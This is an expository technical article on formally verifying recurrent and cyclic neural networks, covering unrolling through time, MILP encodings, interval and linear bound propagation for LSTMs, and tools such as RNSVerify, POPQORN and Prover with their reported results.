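# Verifying recurrent and cyclic neural networks: unrolling through time and circular assume-guarantee proofs

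## Neural networks with loops and what it means to verify them

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small numerical operations, with constants that training has fitted to data. Testing shows how the network behaves on the inputs tried. Neural network verification aims to prove that every input in a given set, usually an infinite one, leads to an acceptable output. People want such proofs mainly for uses where a rare failure could cause serious harm, such as collision avoidance for aircraft.

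Most verification tools accept only networks in which information flows one way, from input to output, but many useful systems contain loops. A speech network uses a memory of earlier sounds to process later ones, and a network that steers a vehicle affects the sensor readings it receives a moment later. The usual way of computing a proof, one layer after another, cannot start on a loop because no layer in it comes first.

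### Feed-forward and recurrent networks

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, defines a network as a graph. Each node holds one number, and every non-input node computes its number from the nodes whose arrows point to it. The graph has to be acyclic, meaning no path of arrows leads from a node back to itself. Such a graph is called a computation graph, and a network whose graph is acyclic is called a feed-forward network.

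The nodes, or neurons, usually form layers. A layer multiplies the vector of incoming values by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and passes the result through a nonlinear function called the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Even tiny networks of this kind are hard to understand. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives one with three neurons between input and output that computes the larger of two numbers exactly, using the identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. With different weights, a network of the same shape returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. This second network seems to approximate the maximum, but we can't tell just by looking at its weights how large its error may be on other inputs.

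A recurrent network takes a sequence of inputs x_1, x_2, and so on, and carries some values from each timestep to the next. These values are its hidden state, h_t. The basic update rule is

h_t = σ(W h_(t-1) + U x_t + b)

where σ is the activation function, the matrix U weights the new input, the matrix W weights the previous hidden state, and b is the bias vector. In a drawing of the network, W appears as arrows that leave the hidden neurons and come straight back to them.

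One neuron is enough to show most of the difficulties. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use this one as their running example:

h_t = max(0, h_(t-1) + x_t), with h_0 = 0

The neuron adds up its inputs, but its state never drops below zero. For the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3, the state is 0.5, 2, 1 and then 0. Suppose every input x_t lies in [-3, 3] and we want to prove that the state h_t stays below 16 for five timesteps. This is true because each step raises the state by at most 3, so the state is at most 15 after five steps, a value it reaches if all five inputs are 3. The claim would not hold for six timesteps, because a sixth input of 3 would bring the state to 18.

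### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network, a constraint on its inputs and a constraint on its outputs. The question is whether the first constraint always implies the second. A counterexample is an input that satisfies the first constraint but whose output violates the second.

Jacoby and colleagues work through a small feed-forward case with one input x, two hidden neurons (neurons between input and output) and one output y:

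y = ReLU(x) + 2 · ReLU(−x)

To check whether x ≤ 5 guarantees y < 20, a verifier typically searches for a counterexample, an x with x ≤ 5 and y ≥ 20. Here x = −10 is one, since the first hidden neuron is then 0, the second is 10, and y is 20, so the property fails. If the search had shown that no such x exists, it would have proved the property. Some papers, including this one, write the violation into the query, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds, which can confuse newcomers to the literature.

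For a recurrent network the query also needs a number of timesteps, which is five in the case of the toy neuron.

According to Albarghouthi, researchers have studied robustness more than any other property. A network is robust if small changes to an input do not change its answer. A robustness query might take one photograph, allow each pixel to vary by up to 0.1, and require the same label for every resulting image. A proof covers only the property in the query, and Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think that choosing the right property is harder than verifying it.

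### Interval bounds, soundness and completeness

Nobody can test infinitely many inputs one by one. The alternative that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation, which passes whole intervals through the network. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from the bounds of the neurons that feed into it.

When x is between −4 and 5 in the earlier small network, the first hidden neuron lies between 0 and 5 and the second between 0 and 4, so y lies between 0 and 5 + 2 × 4 = 13. Because 13 is below 20, this single pass of arithmetic proves the property for every x in the interval.

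The method is less precise when x is between −9 and 5. The second hidden neuron can now reach 9, so the upper bound on y becomes 5 + 18 = 23, while the true maximum is 18, at x = −9. The bound is too high because it combines the first neuron's value at x = 5 with the second neuron's value at x = −9, and no single input produces both. The interval from 0 to 23 is an over-approximation of the true range from 0 to 18, meaning a simpler set that is certain to contain it. The interval also includes values of 20 and above, and the bounds alone are not enough to determine whether those values ever occur.

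A verification method is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Interval bound propagation is sound because its bounds contain every value the network can produce. The last calculation shows that it is incomplete, since y < 20 holds on the whole interval but the bounds fail to prove it. Splitting the input interval at zero proves it with two calculations instead of one. For x from 0 to 5, the second neuron is 0 and y is at most 5. For x from −9 to 0, the first neuron is 0 and y is at most 18. Both bounds are below 20, so y < 20 on the whole interval.

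Modern verifiers rely heavily on over-approximation, usually with tighter shapes than plain intervals. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2025) describes the common method. The verifier rewrites the property as a requirement that some function f of the input never goes below zero, then computes a lower bound for f. For y < 20, a suitable f is 20 − y, and the interval from −4 to 5 gives a lower bound of 20 − 13 = 7, which is above zero, so the property holds.

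Loose bounds are a bigger problem in recurrent networks because approximation errors can pass through the recurrent connections and accumulate over time (Lin and Hong, 2026, *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*). Verification is further complicated when a recurrent network chooses actions, for instance to navigate a robot, because the right action depends on which hidden states are possible in a given situation. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), formal methods typically enclose those hidden states in coarse boxes, with an independent interval for each value. Describing the states exactly would take a lot of computation, and the same paper notes that it is at least as hard as measuring the volume of all inputs on which a network behaves incorrectly.

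### Why exact answers are expensive

The split at zero worked because each ReLU has only two modes. It is either active and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive and returns zero. Once the mode of every ReLU is known, the network is a linear function and the query becomes easy. But n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of modes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with 300 ReLUs each. Checking every combination would mean 2^300 cases, or roughly 10^90. Their tool, Reluplex, splits a ReLU only when it has to, and it proved several properties of these networks.

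The worst case remains bad for any exact method. Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems whose solutions are easy to check but for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired. The original argument for one half of the result was that one can guess a counterexample and check it quickly. This overlooks that a guessed real number might take impossibly long to write down. Sälzer and Lange guess the modes of the ReLUs instead, and what is left is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. (Strictly speaking, it is the search for a counterexample that is NP-complete. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem.)

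Sälzer and Lange show that the search is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs does not exceed a fixed constant.

All of this holds for networks without loops. Bollig proves that verifying feed-forward ReLU networks is decidable for a rich language of properties, meaning that some algorithm always terminates with the right answer. This is not true of recurrent networks in general. Bollig shows that their emptiness problem, which is roughly whether any input sequence, however long, has a given effect, is undecidable. Verification becomes decidable again when the number of timesteps is fixed. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) gives a sound and complete procedure for recurrent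 ReLU networks on runs of bounded length.

### Three kinds of loop

A layer-by-layer verifier processes the computation graph in topological order, meaning that it processes each node only after all the nodes that feed it have values or bounds. A graph has such an order exactly when it is acyclic. The toy neuron feeds itself, so the verifier would need the neuron's bounds before it could compute them. This is why the NeurIPS paper on assume-guarantee reasoning explicitly covers only acyclic graphs. For cyclic graphs, what can replace the topological order depends on the loop.

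The toy neuron has a delayed cycle, meaning that its feedback arrives one timestep later. So h_5 depends on h_4, and h_4 on h_3, but no h_t depends on itself. The values can therefore be computed in time order, even though the drawing shows a loop. Albarghouthi describes the self-loop in such a drawing as shorthand for an infinite family of acyclic graphs, one for each sequence length. If the length is known, making one copy of the network per timestep gives an ordinary feed-forward network. If the length is unknown, there is a first timestep but no fixed last one.

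A loop can also run through an environment that a network controls. In the model of Akintunde and colleagues, the environment has a state, the network receives an observation of that state and returns an action, and a transition function computes the next state from the action. The properties concern the environment over time, for example that a cart is at most 10 units from the start of its track after five steps. The network may well be feed-forward, but verifying it alone would establish little about the cart, because the network's inputs depend on its own earlier actions. The feedback is again delayed, but part of the loop is physics or software outside the network, and the verifier needs a model of that part. Akintunde and colleagues require this model to be given as linear constraints or a linear approximation.

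Both loops can occur together, as in that model, where the controlling networks are recurrent. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, covers the same combination for properties with and without a time limit.

An instantaneous cycle has no delay, so its values must satisfy their equations simultaneously. Without the delay, the toy neuron's equation becomes h = max(0, h + x). For x = −1 the only solution is h = 0, for x = 0 every non-negative number is a solution, and for x = 1 there is no solution, since h would have to equal h + 1. Verifying the value of h therefore requires first showing that a solution exists, and preferably that it is unique. Equilibrium networks raise the same issue, because their output is defined as a solution of z = f(z, x).

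### Contracts

When a system is too large or too complex to verify as a whole, its components can be verified separately. A contract pairs an assumption A about a component's inputs with a guarantee G about its outputs. The triple (A, N, G) states that whenever the input of the component N satisfies A, its output satisfies G. For a single network, this is a verification query in different notation. Contracts are useful because A and G can also describe a larger system's internal values.

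Contracts come from software and hardware verification, where the assumption usually concerns the behaviour of everything around the component. In *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), the triple holds if every system that contains the component and satisfies A also satisfies the guarantee. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed the approach for systems that combine neural networks with conventional parts, and identified the main challenge as finding suitable assumptions and guarantees.

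For the toy neuron, N is a single timestep that takes the old state h and an input x in [-3, 3] and returns the new state. In a triple's guarantee, h refers to the new state. The triple (0 ≤ h ≤ 12, N, 0 ≤ h ≤ 15) is true, but (0 ≤ h ≤ 15, N, 0 ≤ h ≤ 15) is false because an old state of 15 and an input of 3 give a new state of 18.

In a feed-forward network, contracts form a chain. The first assumption is the given input constraint, and each guarantee becomes the assumption of the next component. In a loop, the guarantee returns to the component it came from, so the proof may assume its own conclusion. Whether that is harmless depends on the delay. Suppose the input is always 0. Then the triple (0 ≤ h ≤ 15, N, 0 ≤ h ≤ 15) is true. With the delay, the state starts at 0 and each step preserves the bound, so h stays below 16. Without the delay, the triple is still true, but h = 100 also solves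 h = max(0, h + 0) and violates the bound.

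## Unrolling a recurrent network into a feed-forward one

The most direct way to handle a delayed cycle is to unroll it, replacing the loop with one copy of the network per timestep. Jacoby and colleagues credit Akintunde and colleagues with the first verification method for recurrent networks, which relies on a proof that the unrolled network is equivalent to the original.

### One copy per timestep

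A recurrent network can update its hidden state by h_t = ReLU(W h_(t-1) + U x_t), starting from h_0 = 0, and output ReLU(V h_n) after the last timestep n, where V is the output weight matrix. Akintunde and colleagues leave out the bias vector, which can be replaced by an extra input that always equals 1.

The unrolled network receives the whole sequence x_1, ..., x_n as one long vector. Its layer t has to compute h_t, for which it needs h_(t-1) and x_t. The hidden state comes from the layer just before. The input is more awkward, because in a strictly layered network x_3 has to pass through layers 1 and 2 before layer 3 can use it. There are two ways to arrange this:

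- Input on Start multiplies every input by U in the first layer and carries the products forward until they are needed.
- Input on Demand carries the raw inputs forward and multiplies each one by U only in the layer that uses it.

For three timesteps, the weight matrices are as follows. A semicolon starts a new row of blocks, 0 is a block of zeros, and I is the identity matrix, which copies a value unchanged.

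| Layer | Input on Start | Input on Demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [U 0 0; 0 U 0; 0 0 U] | [U 0 0; 0 I 0; 0 0 I] |
| 2 | [W I 0; 0 0 I] | [W U 0; 0 0 I] |
| 3 | [W I] | [W U] |
| Output | V | V |

The top row of each matrix in layers 1 to 3 produces the hidden state, and the rows below it pass on the inputs for later time steps. In layer 2 of Input on Demand, for example, the incoming vector is (h_1, x_2, x_3). The top row gives W h_1 + U x_2, which becomes h_2 after the ReLU, and the bottom row passes on x_3. Longer sequences follow the same pattern, with each layer passing on one fewer input than the layer before it.

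The nodes that carry inputs must not apply a ReLU, because it would turn negative values into zero. With the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3, the toy neuron from the previous section ends at 0. If these nodes applied a ReLU, the −1 and −3 would become 0 and the neuron would end at 2. If a tool requires a ReLU at every node, two nodes can carry a value v, since v = ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v).

For each waiting input, Input on Start carries one number per hidden neuron, while Input on Demand carries one per input neuron. In a network with 2 input neurons and 16 hidden neurons, that is 16 numbers versus 2.

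### The equivalence theorem

Akintunde and colleagues prove by induction over the layers that, for both variants, the recurrent network and its length-n unrolling give the same output on every input sequence of length n. The top block of layer 1 is ReLU(U x_1), which equals h_1 because h_0 is zero. If the top block of layer t−1 equals h_(t-1), then layer t computes ReLU(W h_(t-1) + U x_t), which is h_t by definition. So layer n holds h_n, and the output layer applies V to it, as the recurrent network does.

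The two networks agree exactly, so unrolling adds no approximation. A property of length-n sequences holds for the recurrent network if and only if it holds for the unrolled one. We can turn a counterexample for the unrolled network into a counterexample sequence for the recurrent one by cutting the long input vector into n pieces. Any sound and complete verifier for feed-forward networks therefore gives a sound and complete method for recurrent networks at a fixed length. The theorem concerns the output after the last timestep, but a query can also cover earlier timesteps, since the unrolled network's intermediate layers contain the hidden states from those timesteps.

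### The toy neuron over five timesteps

The toy neuron has W = U = 1, so the two variants coincide. Unrolling it for five timesteps gives

h_1 = max(0, x_1)
h_2 = max(0, h_1 + x_2)
h_3 = max(0, h_2 + x_3)
h_4 = max(0, h_3 + x_4)
h_5 = max(0, h_4 + x_5)

with every x_t in [-3, 3]. There is now a first equation, so interval bound propagation can start. The sum inside the first maximum lies in [-3, 3], so h_1 lies in [0, 3]. Adding x_2 gives a sum in [-3, 6], so h_2 lies in [0, 6]. The next three steps give [0, 9], [0, 12] and [0, 15]. Every upper bound is below 16, which proves the property for all five timesteps.

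The bound of 15 is also the true maximum, which is unusual for interval bounds. It happens here because every weight is positive, so the inputs that maximise one state also maximise the next.

### Encoding the network as a mixed-integer linear program

When interval bounds are too loose, a verifier can pass the unrolled network to an exact solver. Akintunde and colleagues translate the network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Only the ReLUs in the network are nonlinear.

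Suppose h = ReLU(z), and earlier bounds show that z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always active and the encoding is simply h = z. If u is at most 0, the encoding is h = 0. Otherwise the ReLU is undecided, and it needs a binary variable δ, which is either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u · δ
h ≤ z − l · (1 − δ)

With δ = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with the second forces h = z. With δ = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0. This is usually called the big-M encoding, after a version that uses one large constant M in place of the individual bounds. The bounds have to be valid. If u is too small, for example, the encoding excludes behavior the network can produce, and a proof based on it is invalid.

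All five ReLUs of the unrolled toy neuron are undecided, because the sum at timestep t can be anything from −3 to 3t. The program therefore has five binary variables and 2^5 = 32 combinations of modes. To look for a violation at the last timestep, we add the constraint h_5 ≥ 16. The solver does not have to go through the combinations here, because the constraint h_5 ≤ 15 · δ_5 already limits h_5 to 15. In larger networks it usually has to branch, fixing some binary variables to 0 or 1 and solving the resulting cases separately.

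### Checking an agent over a fixed number of steps

Akintunde and colleagues wanted to verify recurrent networks used as controllers, so their program also includes the environment. They check two kinds of property with a time limit. The first is that a condition C holds after exactly k steps. The second is that a condition C2 becomes true within k steps and C1 holds until then.

To check the property "C after k steps", the procedure starts with the constraints on the initial state. For each step, it adds constraints for the observation, the network that chooses the action and the change in the environment. It then adds the negation of C and calls the solver. The property holds if there is no solution, and any solution describes a run that violates it. To check that C1 holds until C2 becomes true within k steps, the procedure goes forward one step at a time and keeps only the runs on which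 C2 has not yet been true. It reports failure if one of these runs violates C1 or if any remain after k steps, and success once none remain.

The team built this into a tool called RNSVerify, which uses the commercial solver Gurobi, and tested it on a simulated pendulum. A recurrent network with 16 hidden neurons pushes the pendulum left or right with a fixed force and is supposed to keep it upright. The pendulum starts at or slightly to the right of vertical, possibly already moving further right. The property is that after n steps it leans no more than an angle ε to the left. The tests covered four values of ε and up to eight steps, on a laptop processor with 4 GB of memory. For ε = π/10 (18 degrees), the program sizes and solving times were:

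| Steps | Variables, Input on Start | Variables, Input on Demand | Time, Input on Start | Time, Input on Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 736 | 620 | 0.052 s | 0.060 s |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 2.578 s | 2.176 s |
| 6 | 5,788 | 3,008 | 73.97 s | 13.99 s |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693.2 s | 0.689 s |

Input on Demand was faster in every case from four steps onwards, probably because its program is smaller. At eight steps it was at least several hundred times faster for every ε. The paper reports that it was faster in all cases, but its own measurements show a few exceptions at two and three steps.

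Solving time drops from 31.93 seconds at seven steps to 0.689 seconds at eight, probably because the property fails at eight steps and the solver finds a violation quickly. Solving time depends on the answer as well as on size, because a solver can stop at the first counterexample it finds but has to rule out every case to prove a property.

A counterexample can reveal a specific fault in the network. In one, with three steps and ε = π/70, the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the network pushes it left three times in a row without correcting the fall. The suggested remedy is to retrain the network and verify it again. Strictly speaking, even a positive answer would have applied only to an approximation of the pendulum, because its real equations are not linear and were replaced with a ReLU network trained to approximate them.

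### What the copies cost

Unrolling a network with n memory neurons for t timesteps adds (t − 1) · n neurons by Jacoby and colleagues' count, so the network's size grows linearly with the number of timesteps. The worst-case solving time grows exponentially with that size. For example, a network with 16 hidden neurons unrolled for eight timesteps can have 128 undecided ReLUs. Each can be active or inactive, which gives 2^128 combinations.

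RNSVerify's programs grow faster than this. The action at each step depends on all observations so far, and the procedure adds a new unrolling for every action, first of length 1, then of length 2, and so on. Over eight steps, that makes 1 + 2 + ... + 8 = 36 copies of the hidden layer, although eight would be enough to compute all the hidden states. The waiting inputs add further variables, which is why the eight-step program in the table has eight times as many variables as the two-step program, even with Input on Demand.

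Jacoby and colleagues tested RNSVerify on a small speaker recognition network. For a sequence of 180 timesteps, it had not finished after 24 hours. Their own tool answered the same query in 2.5 seconds by using an invariant, which needs no copies of the network and is explained in a later section. Speech is a realistic test because its sequences can run to hundreds of timesteps.

### Encoding the recurrence directly

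Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, avoid much of this overhead by encoding the recurrence directly in the MILP, without an intermediate feed-forward network. The program has variables for the hidden state at each timestep, and its constraints define h_t from h_(t-1) and the current input. Each input is a variable that can appear in any constraint, so it doesn't have to be carried through the layers. The encoding also allows several recurrent layers and non-deterministic environments, where the same action can lead to several possible next states. It remains sound and complete for properties with a time limit. The paper is a short abstract without experiments.

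Hosseini and colleagues developed the idea further in 2025 under the name Recursive MILP and extended it to several agents. To build the program for timestep t, the algorithm first builds the one for t − 1. It then adds variables for the new environment state and hidden states, and constraints linking them to the old ones. If a single timestep needs m variables, the program for t timesteps needs at most (t + 1) · m, so the number of variables now grows linearly for the whole loop, including the environment.

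The 2025 method also tries to remove binary variables before the solver starts, using cheap bounds from a technique called Bound Propagation through Time. The paper illustrates this with a small recurrent network whose two inputs x_1 and x_2 lie between 0 and 1 at every timestep (the subscripts here number the inputs, not the timesteps):

y_1 = ReLU(x_2 − x_1)
y_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2)
z_t = ReLU(z_(t-1) + y_1 − y_2), with z_0 = 0

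Suppose we want to prove that z is at most 2 after three timesteps. Interval bounds put y_1 between 0 and 1 and y_2 between 0 and 2, which allows z to rise by 1 at every step and reach 3. But z actually stays at 0, because y_2 is always at least as large as y_1. The intervals treat y_1 and y_2 as independent, so they can't prove the property, but the MILP can because it includes the inputs that y_1 and y_2 share. The intervals still help by showing that x_1 + x_2 is never negative, so the ReLU in y_2 is always active and needs no binary variable. This step is called adaptive splitting.

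For a comparison, the team trained a controller with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons each for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with wind. The property was that the lander's tilt stays below ε after t steps. These are the solving times in seconds for ε = π/30 (6 degrees), with a limit of 10,000 seconds:

| Steps | RNSVerify | Direct encoding | Recursive MILP with bounds and splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
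| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | over the limit | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | over the limit | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | over the limit | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the direct encoding, which is about 100 times as fast as RNSVerify at five steps. Bounds and splitting help most at the shortest horizons, where the bounds alone give an answer almost instantly. From four steps onwards, they make the direct encoding 1.3 to 4 times as fast across all three values of ε. The paper describes the gain at longer horizons as around an order of magnitude, but its table does not support that. The team ran all three methods, using its own implementation of the 2023 encoding. The comparison covers only one controller.

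The direct encoding does not remove the exponential worst case. Going from five to ten steps doubles the number of ReLUs, but the direct encoding took 18 times as long and the improved version about 8 times as long. In another experiment, where two or four agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks, Hosseini and colleagues found that verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of timesteps.

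### What a fixed horizon leaves unproved

A proof for five timesteps does not cover the sixth, when the toy neuron can break its bound. To verify a longer sequence, the user has to build and solve a larger program.

Hosseini and colleagues list the properties with no time limit that a bounded check can still settle. For example, proving that a pendulum always reaches the upright position within 20 steps also proves that it eventually gets there. A single unsafe run of any length disproves the claim that a system is always safe. But no bounded check can prove that claim, which is usually what people want to know about a controller with no fixed stopping time. Proving it takes an argument that covers all timesteps at once, such as an inductive invariant.

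### Which current tools accept recurrent networks

The main public comparison of verifiers is VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run all tools on the same problems. The descriptions of three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV, mention recurrent networks. These tools came first, third and fifth respectively in both 2025 and 2026. The bound propagation library behind α,β-CROWN supports recurrent networks and many other architectures. PyRAT and NNV compute sets that contain all reachable values, and NNV can also compute some of these sets exactly.

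These descriptions come from the teams that built the tools, and the competition has done little to test them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the network types of all 25 scored benchmarks, and none is recurrent. Even the benchmark for predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings over time uses convolutional networks, which process a fixed window of readings all at once. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give network types for 25 of the 30 scored benchmarks, and none of those 25 includes a recurrent network.

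The competition does include feedback through an environment, but in feed-forward form. One benchmark in both years tests whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable. Its designers trained a shallow ReLU network to imitate the drone's dynamics, so the tools receive an ordinary network without loops. CORA, another competing tool, can verify a controller together with the system it controls over some time horizon, but the competition does not test this ability.

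In principle, any verifier that handles fully connected ReLU layers can process a recurrent network once someone has unrolled it, provided the result is not too large. A change to VNN-LIB, the competition's file format for queries, may make this easier. The old version could not express properties that involve several applications of the same network. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 2.0, released in 2026, removes this limitation. A user should then be able to describe a timestep once, apply it five times and require the hidden state that each application outputs to equal the one that the next takes as input. PyRAT's developers have already added support for queries with several networks.

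## Computing bounds through many timesteps

When an unrolled network is too large for an exact solver, a verifier can still compute sound but incomplete bounds on its output. For many recurrent networks there are few alternatives, because the MILP encoding requires piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU. The cells that became standard for speech and text use curved functions and multiply their outputs together.

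### The LSTM cell

The best-known of these cells is long short-term memory, or LSTM. It carries two vectors from one timestep to the next, the hidden state h_t and the cell state c_t:

f_t = sigmoid(W_f h_(t-1) + U_f x_t + b_f)
i_t = sigmoid(W_i h_(t-1) + U_i x_t + b_i)
o_t = sigmoid(W_o h_(t-1) + U_o x_t + b_o)
g_t = tanh(W_g h_(t-1) + U_g x_t + b_g)
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

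The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vectors f_t, i_t and o_t act as gates. The cell keeps an old value in c_(t-1) when the corresponding entry of the forget gate f_t is close to 1, and loses it when that entry is close to 0. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has fewer gates and no separate cell state, but it also multiplies gates by stored values.

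A verifier can enclose a sigmoid or tanh curve between two straight lines, but the products in the update are harder to bound. The last line of the update has the form sigmoid(x) · tanh(y), and the forget gate contributes sigmoid(x) · y. Each product depends on two variables, so its graph is a surface. The surface bends upwards in some places and downwards in others, and it rises with x where y is positive but falls with x where y is negative. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* that the tightest linear bounds for such a product have no closed form, unlike those for ReLU, sigmoid or tanh alone.

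### Two planes around a product

A stripped-down cell shows how the bounds work:

h_t = sigmoid(x_t) · tanh(h_(t-1)), with h_0 = 1

Every x_t lies in [-1, 1], and we want to prove that the state decreases from the first timestep to the second, i.e. h_1 − h_2 > 0.

Interval bounds put h_1 between 0.20 and 0.56, and h_2 at no more than 0.37. The resulting lower bound on h_1 − h_2 is 0.20 − 0.37 = −0.17, which is too loose to prove the property because intervals treat the two states as independent.

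To keep the connection between the two states, we can enclose h_2 between two planes. The pair (x_2, h_1) lies in a box, with x_2 in [-1, 1] and h_1 in [0.20, 0.56]. Everywhere on this box,

0.04 x_2 + 0.23 h_1 + 0.04 ≤ h_2 ≤ 0.05 x_2 + 0.63 h_1 − 0.02

The next step is backward substitution. We start from the quantity in the query and replace the latest state with its bound. Because h_2 has a minus sign, we need its upper plane:

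h_1 − h_2 ≥ h_1 − (0.05 x_2 + 0.63 h_1 − 0.02) = 0.37 h_1 − 0.05 x_2 + 0.02

Now h_1 has a positive coefficient, so we need a lower bound for it. The line h_1 ≥ 0.17 x_1 + 0.37 is valid for every x_1 in [-1, 1], and it gives

h_1 − h_2 ≥ 0.063 x_1 − 0.05 x_2 + 0.157

The right-hand side now depends only on the inputs and is smallest at x_1 = −1 and x_2 = 1, where it is 0.044. This is positive, so the property holds. The true minimum is about 0.057.

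Bounding a full LSTM works the same way, with more substitutions per timestep. The verifier replaces h_t by an expression in o_t and c_t, then replaces those by expressions in c_(t-1), h_(t-1) and x_t, and continues back to the first timestep. The planes at each timestep depend on the box there, so the verifier must first bound the values at that timestep with a separate backward substitution. For T timesteps, this takes roughly T²/2 passes through a cell.

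### How the error grows

The bound of 0.044 falls short of 0.057 because the planes do not touch the surface everywhere. This error comes from relaxing single cells. Later cells then transform it, and may enlarge it. As a rough model, suppose that each timestep multiplies the existing error by a factor ρ and adds a new error δ:

e_t = ρ e_(t-1) + δ

With δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, the error never exceeds 0.02, however long the sequence is. After 20 timesteps, the error reaches 0.2 with ρ = 1 and exceeds 66 with ρ = 1.5.

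In practice δ grows too. At the centre of the box, the gap between the best two planes around sigmoid(x) · tanh(y) is roughly half the product of the sigmoid's range and the tanh's range. If accumulated error doubles both ranges, the gap roughly quadruples. A better relaxation of the single cell lowers δ, but it can't do much to limit error growth in a network that amplifies errors.

### POPQORN

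In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) present what they describe as the first robustness guarantees for recurrent networks. Their method uses gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search, to find the planes, and then substitutes backwards. They derive bounds for plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, but their experiments cover only the first two.

In the main experiment, a network reads the image of a handwritten digit in 4, 7 or 14 slices, one per timestep. The result for each image is a certified radius, the largest ε for which the method can prove that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to ε. The team also ran an attack, which searches for a small change that does alter the label, and computed an estimate of the smallest such change, which comes without a guarantee. These are the averages for LSTMs with 32 hidden neurons:

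| Timesteps | Certified radius | Estimate without guarantee | Change found by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.0924 | 0.2635 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 0.3148 |

The smallest harmful change lies between the certified radius and the change the attack found. The attack's change is 13 times the certified radius at 4 timesteps and 32 times at 14. The certified radius halves over that range, but the networks do not seem to become easier to attack, so most of the decline probably comes from error accumulating in the bounds. This is only indirect evidence, because the team trained a separate network for each length and a better attack might find smaller changes.

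Running time also grows faster than sequence length. On a server with 16 graphics processors, 1,000 images took about 4 hours at 4 timesteps and a day at 14.

### Prover

Ryou and colleagues built a tool called Prover that replaces the gradient search with a faster method. Prover picks 100 random points in the box and solves a small linear program to find the plane that lies as close as possible below the surface at those points. The plane may still cut through the surface between them, so Prover computes how far the plane rises above the surface at worst and lowers it by that amount. This computation is exact because the maximum can only occur at a corner of the box or at one of a few points given by simple equations. Prover finds the upper plane the same way.

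The paper's second idea is to choose planes for their effect on the final query, because the plane that fits a single product best is not always the one that helps most with that query. Prover computes five candidate planes, one from points across the whole box and four from points in triangular parts of it. All five are valid on the whole box, and so is any weighted average of them. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights for all the products together to raise the final bound. Ryou and colleagues call the basic version LP and the one with adjusted weights OPT.

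On an LSTM that reads digits in 7 slices, both versions certified larger radii than POPQORN. With a change to the first slice only, LP took 65 seconds per image, OPT took 348 and POPQORN took 2,160. The comparison used ten images. All three methods certified smaller radii for early slices than for late ones. Ryou and colleagues attribute this to error passing through the remaining timesteps. Early inputs can also have more influence on the answer, so some of the difference may be real. Ko and colleagues suggest this for pen strokes, where a change to one point shifts the points after it.

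A further experiment allowed changes of up to 0.01 in all slices at once. These are the shares of correctly classified images that Prover certified, for networks with 32 hidden neurons per layer:

| Timesteps | LSTM layers | LP | OPT | Time per image, OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 4 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 s |
| 4 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s |
| 7 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 s |

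Extra layers hurt LP badly but not OPT, so a better choice of planes can make up for the loss from depth, but it recovers little of the loss from extra timesteps. Going from 4 to 7 timesteps lowers LP's result by 33 percentage points and OPT's by 28.

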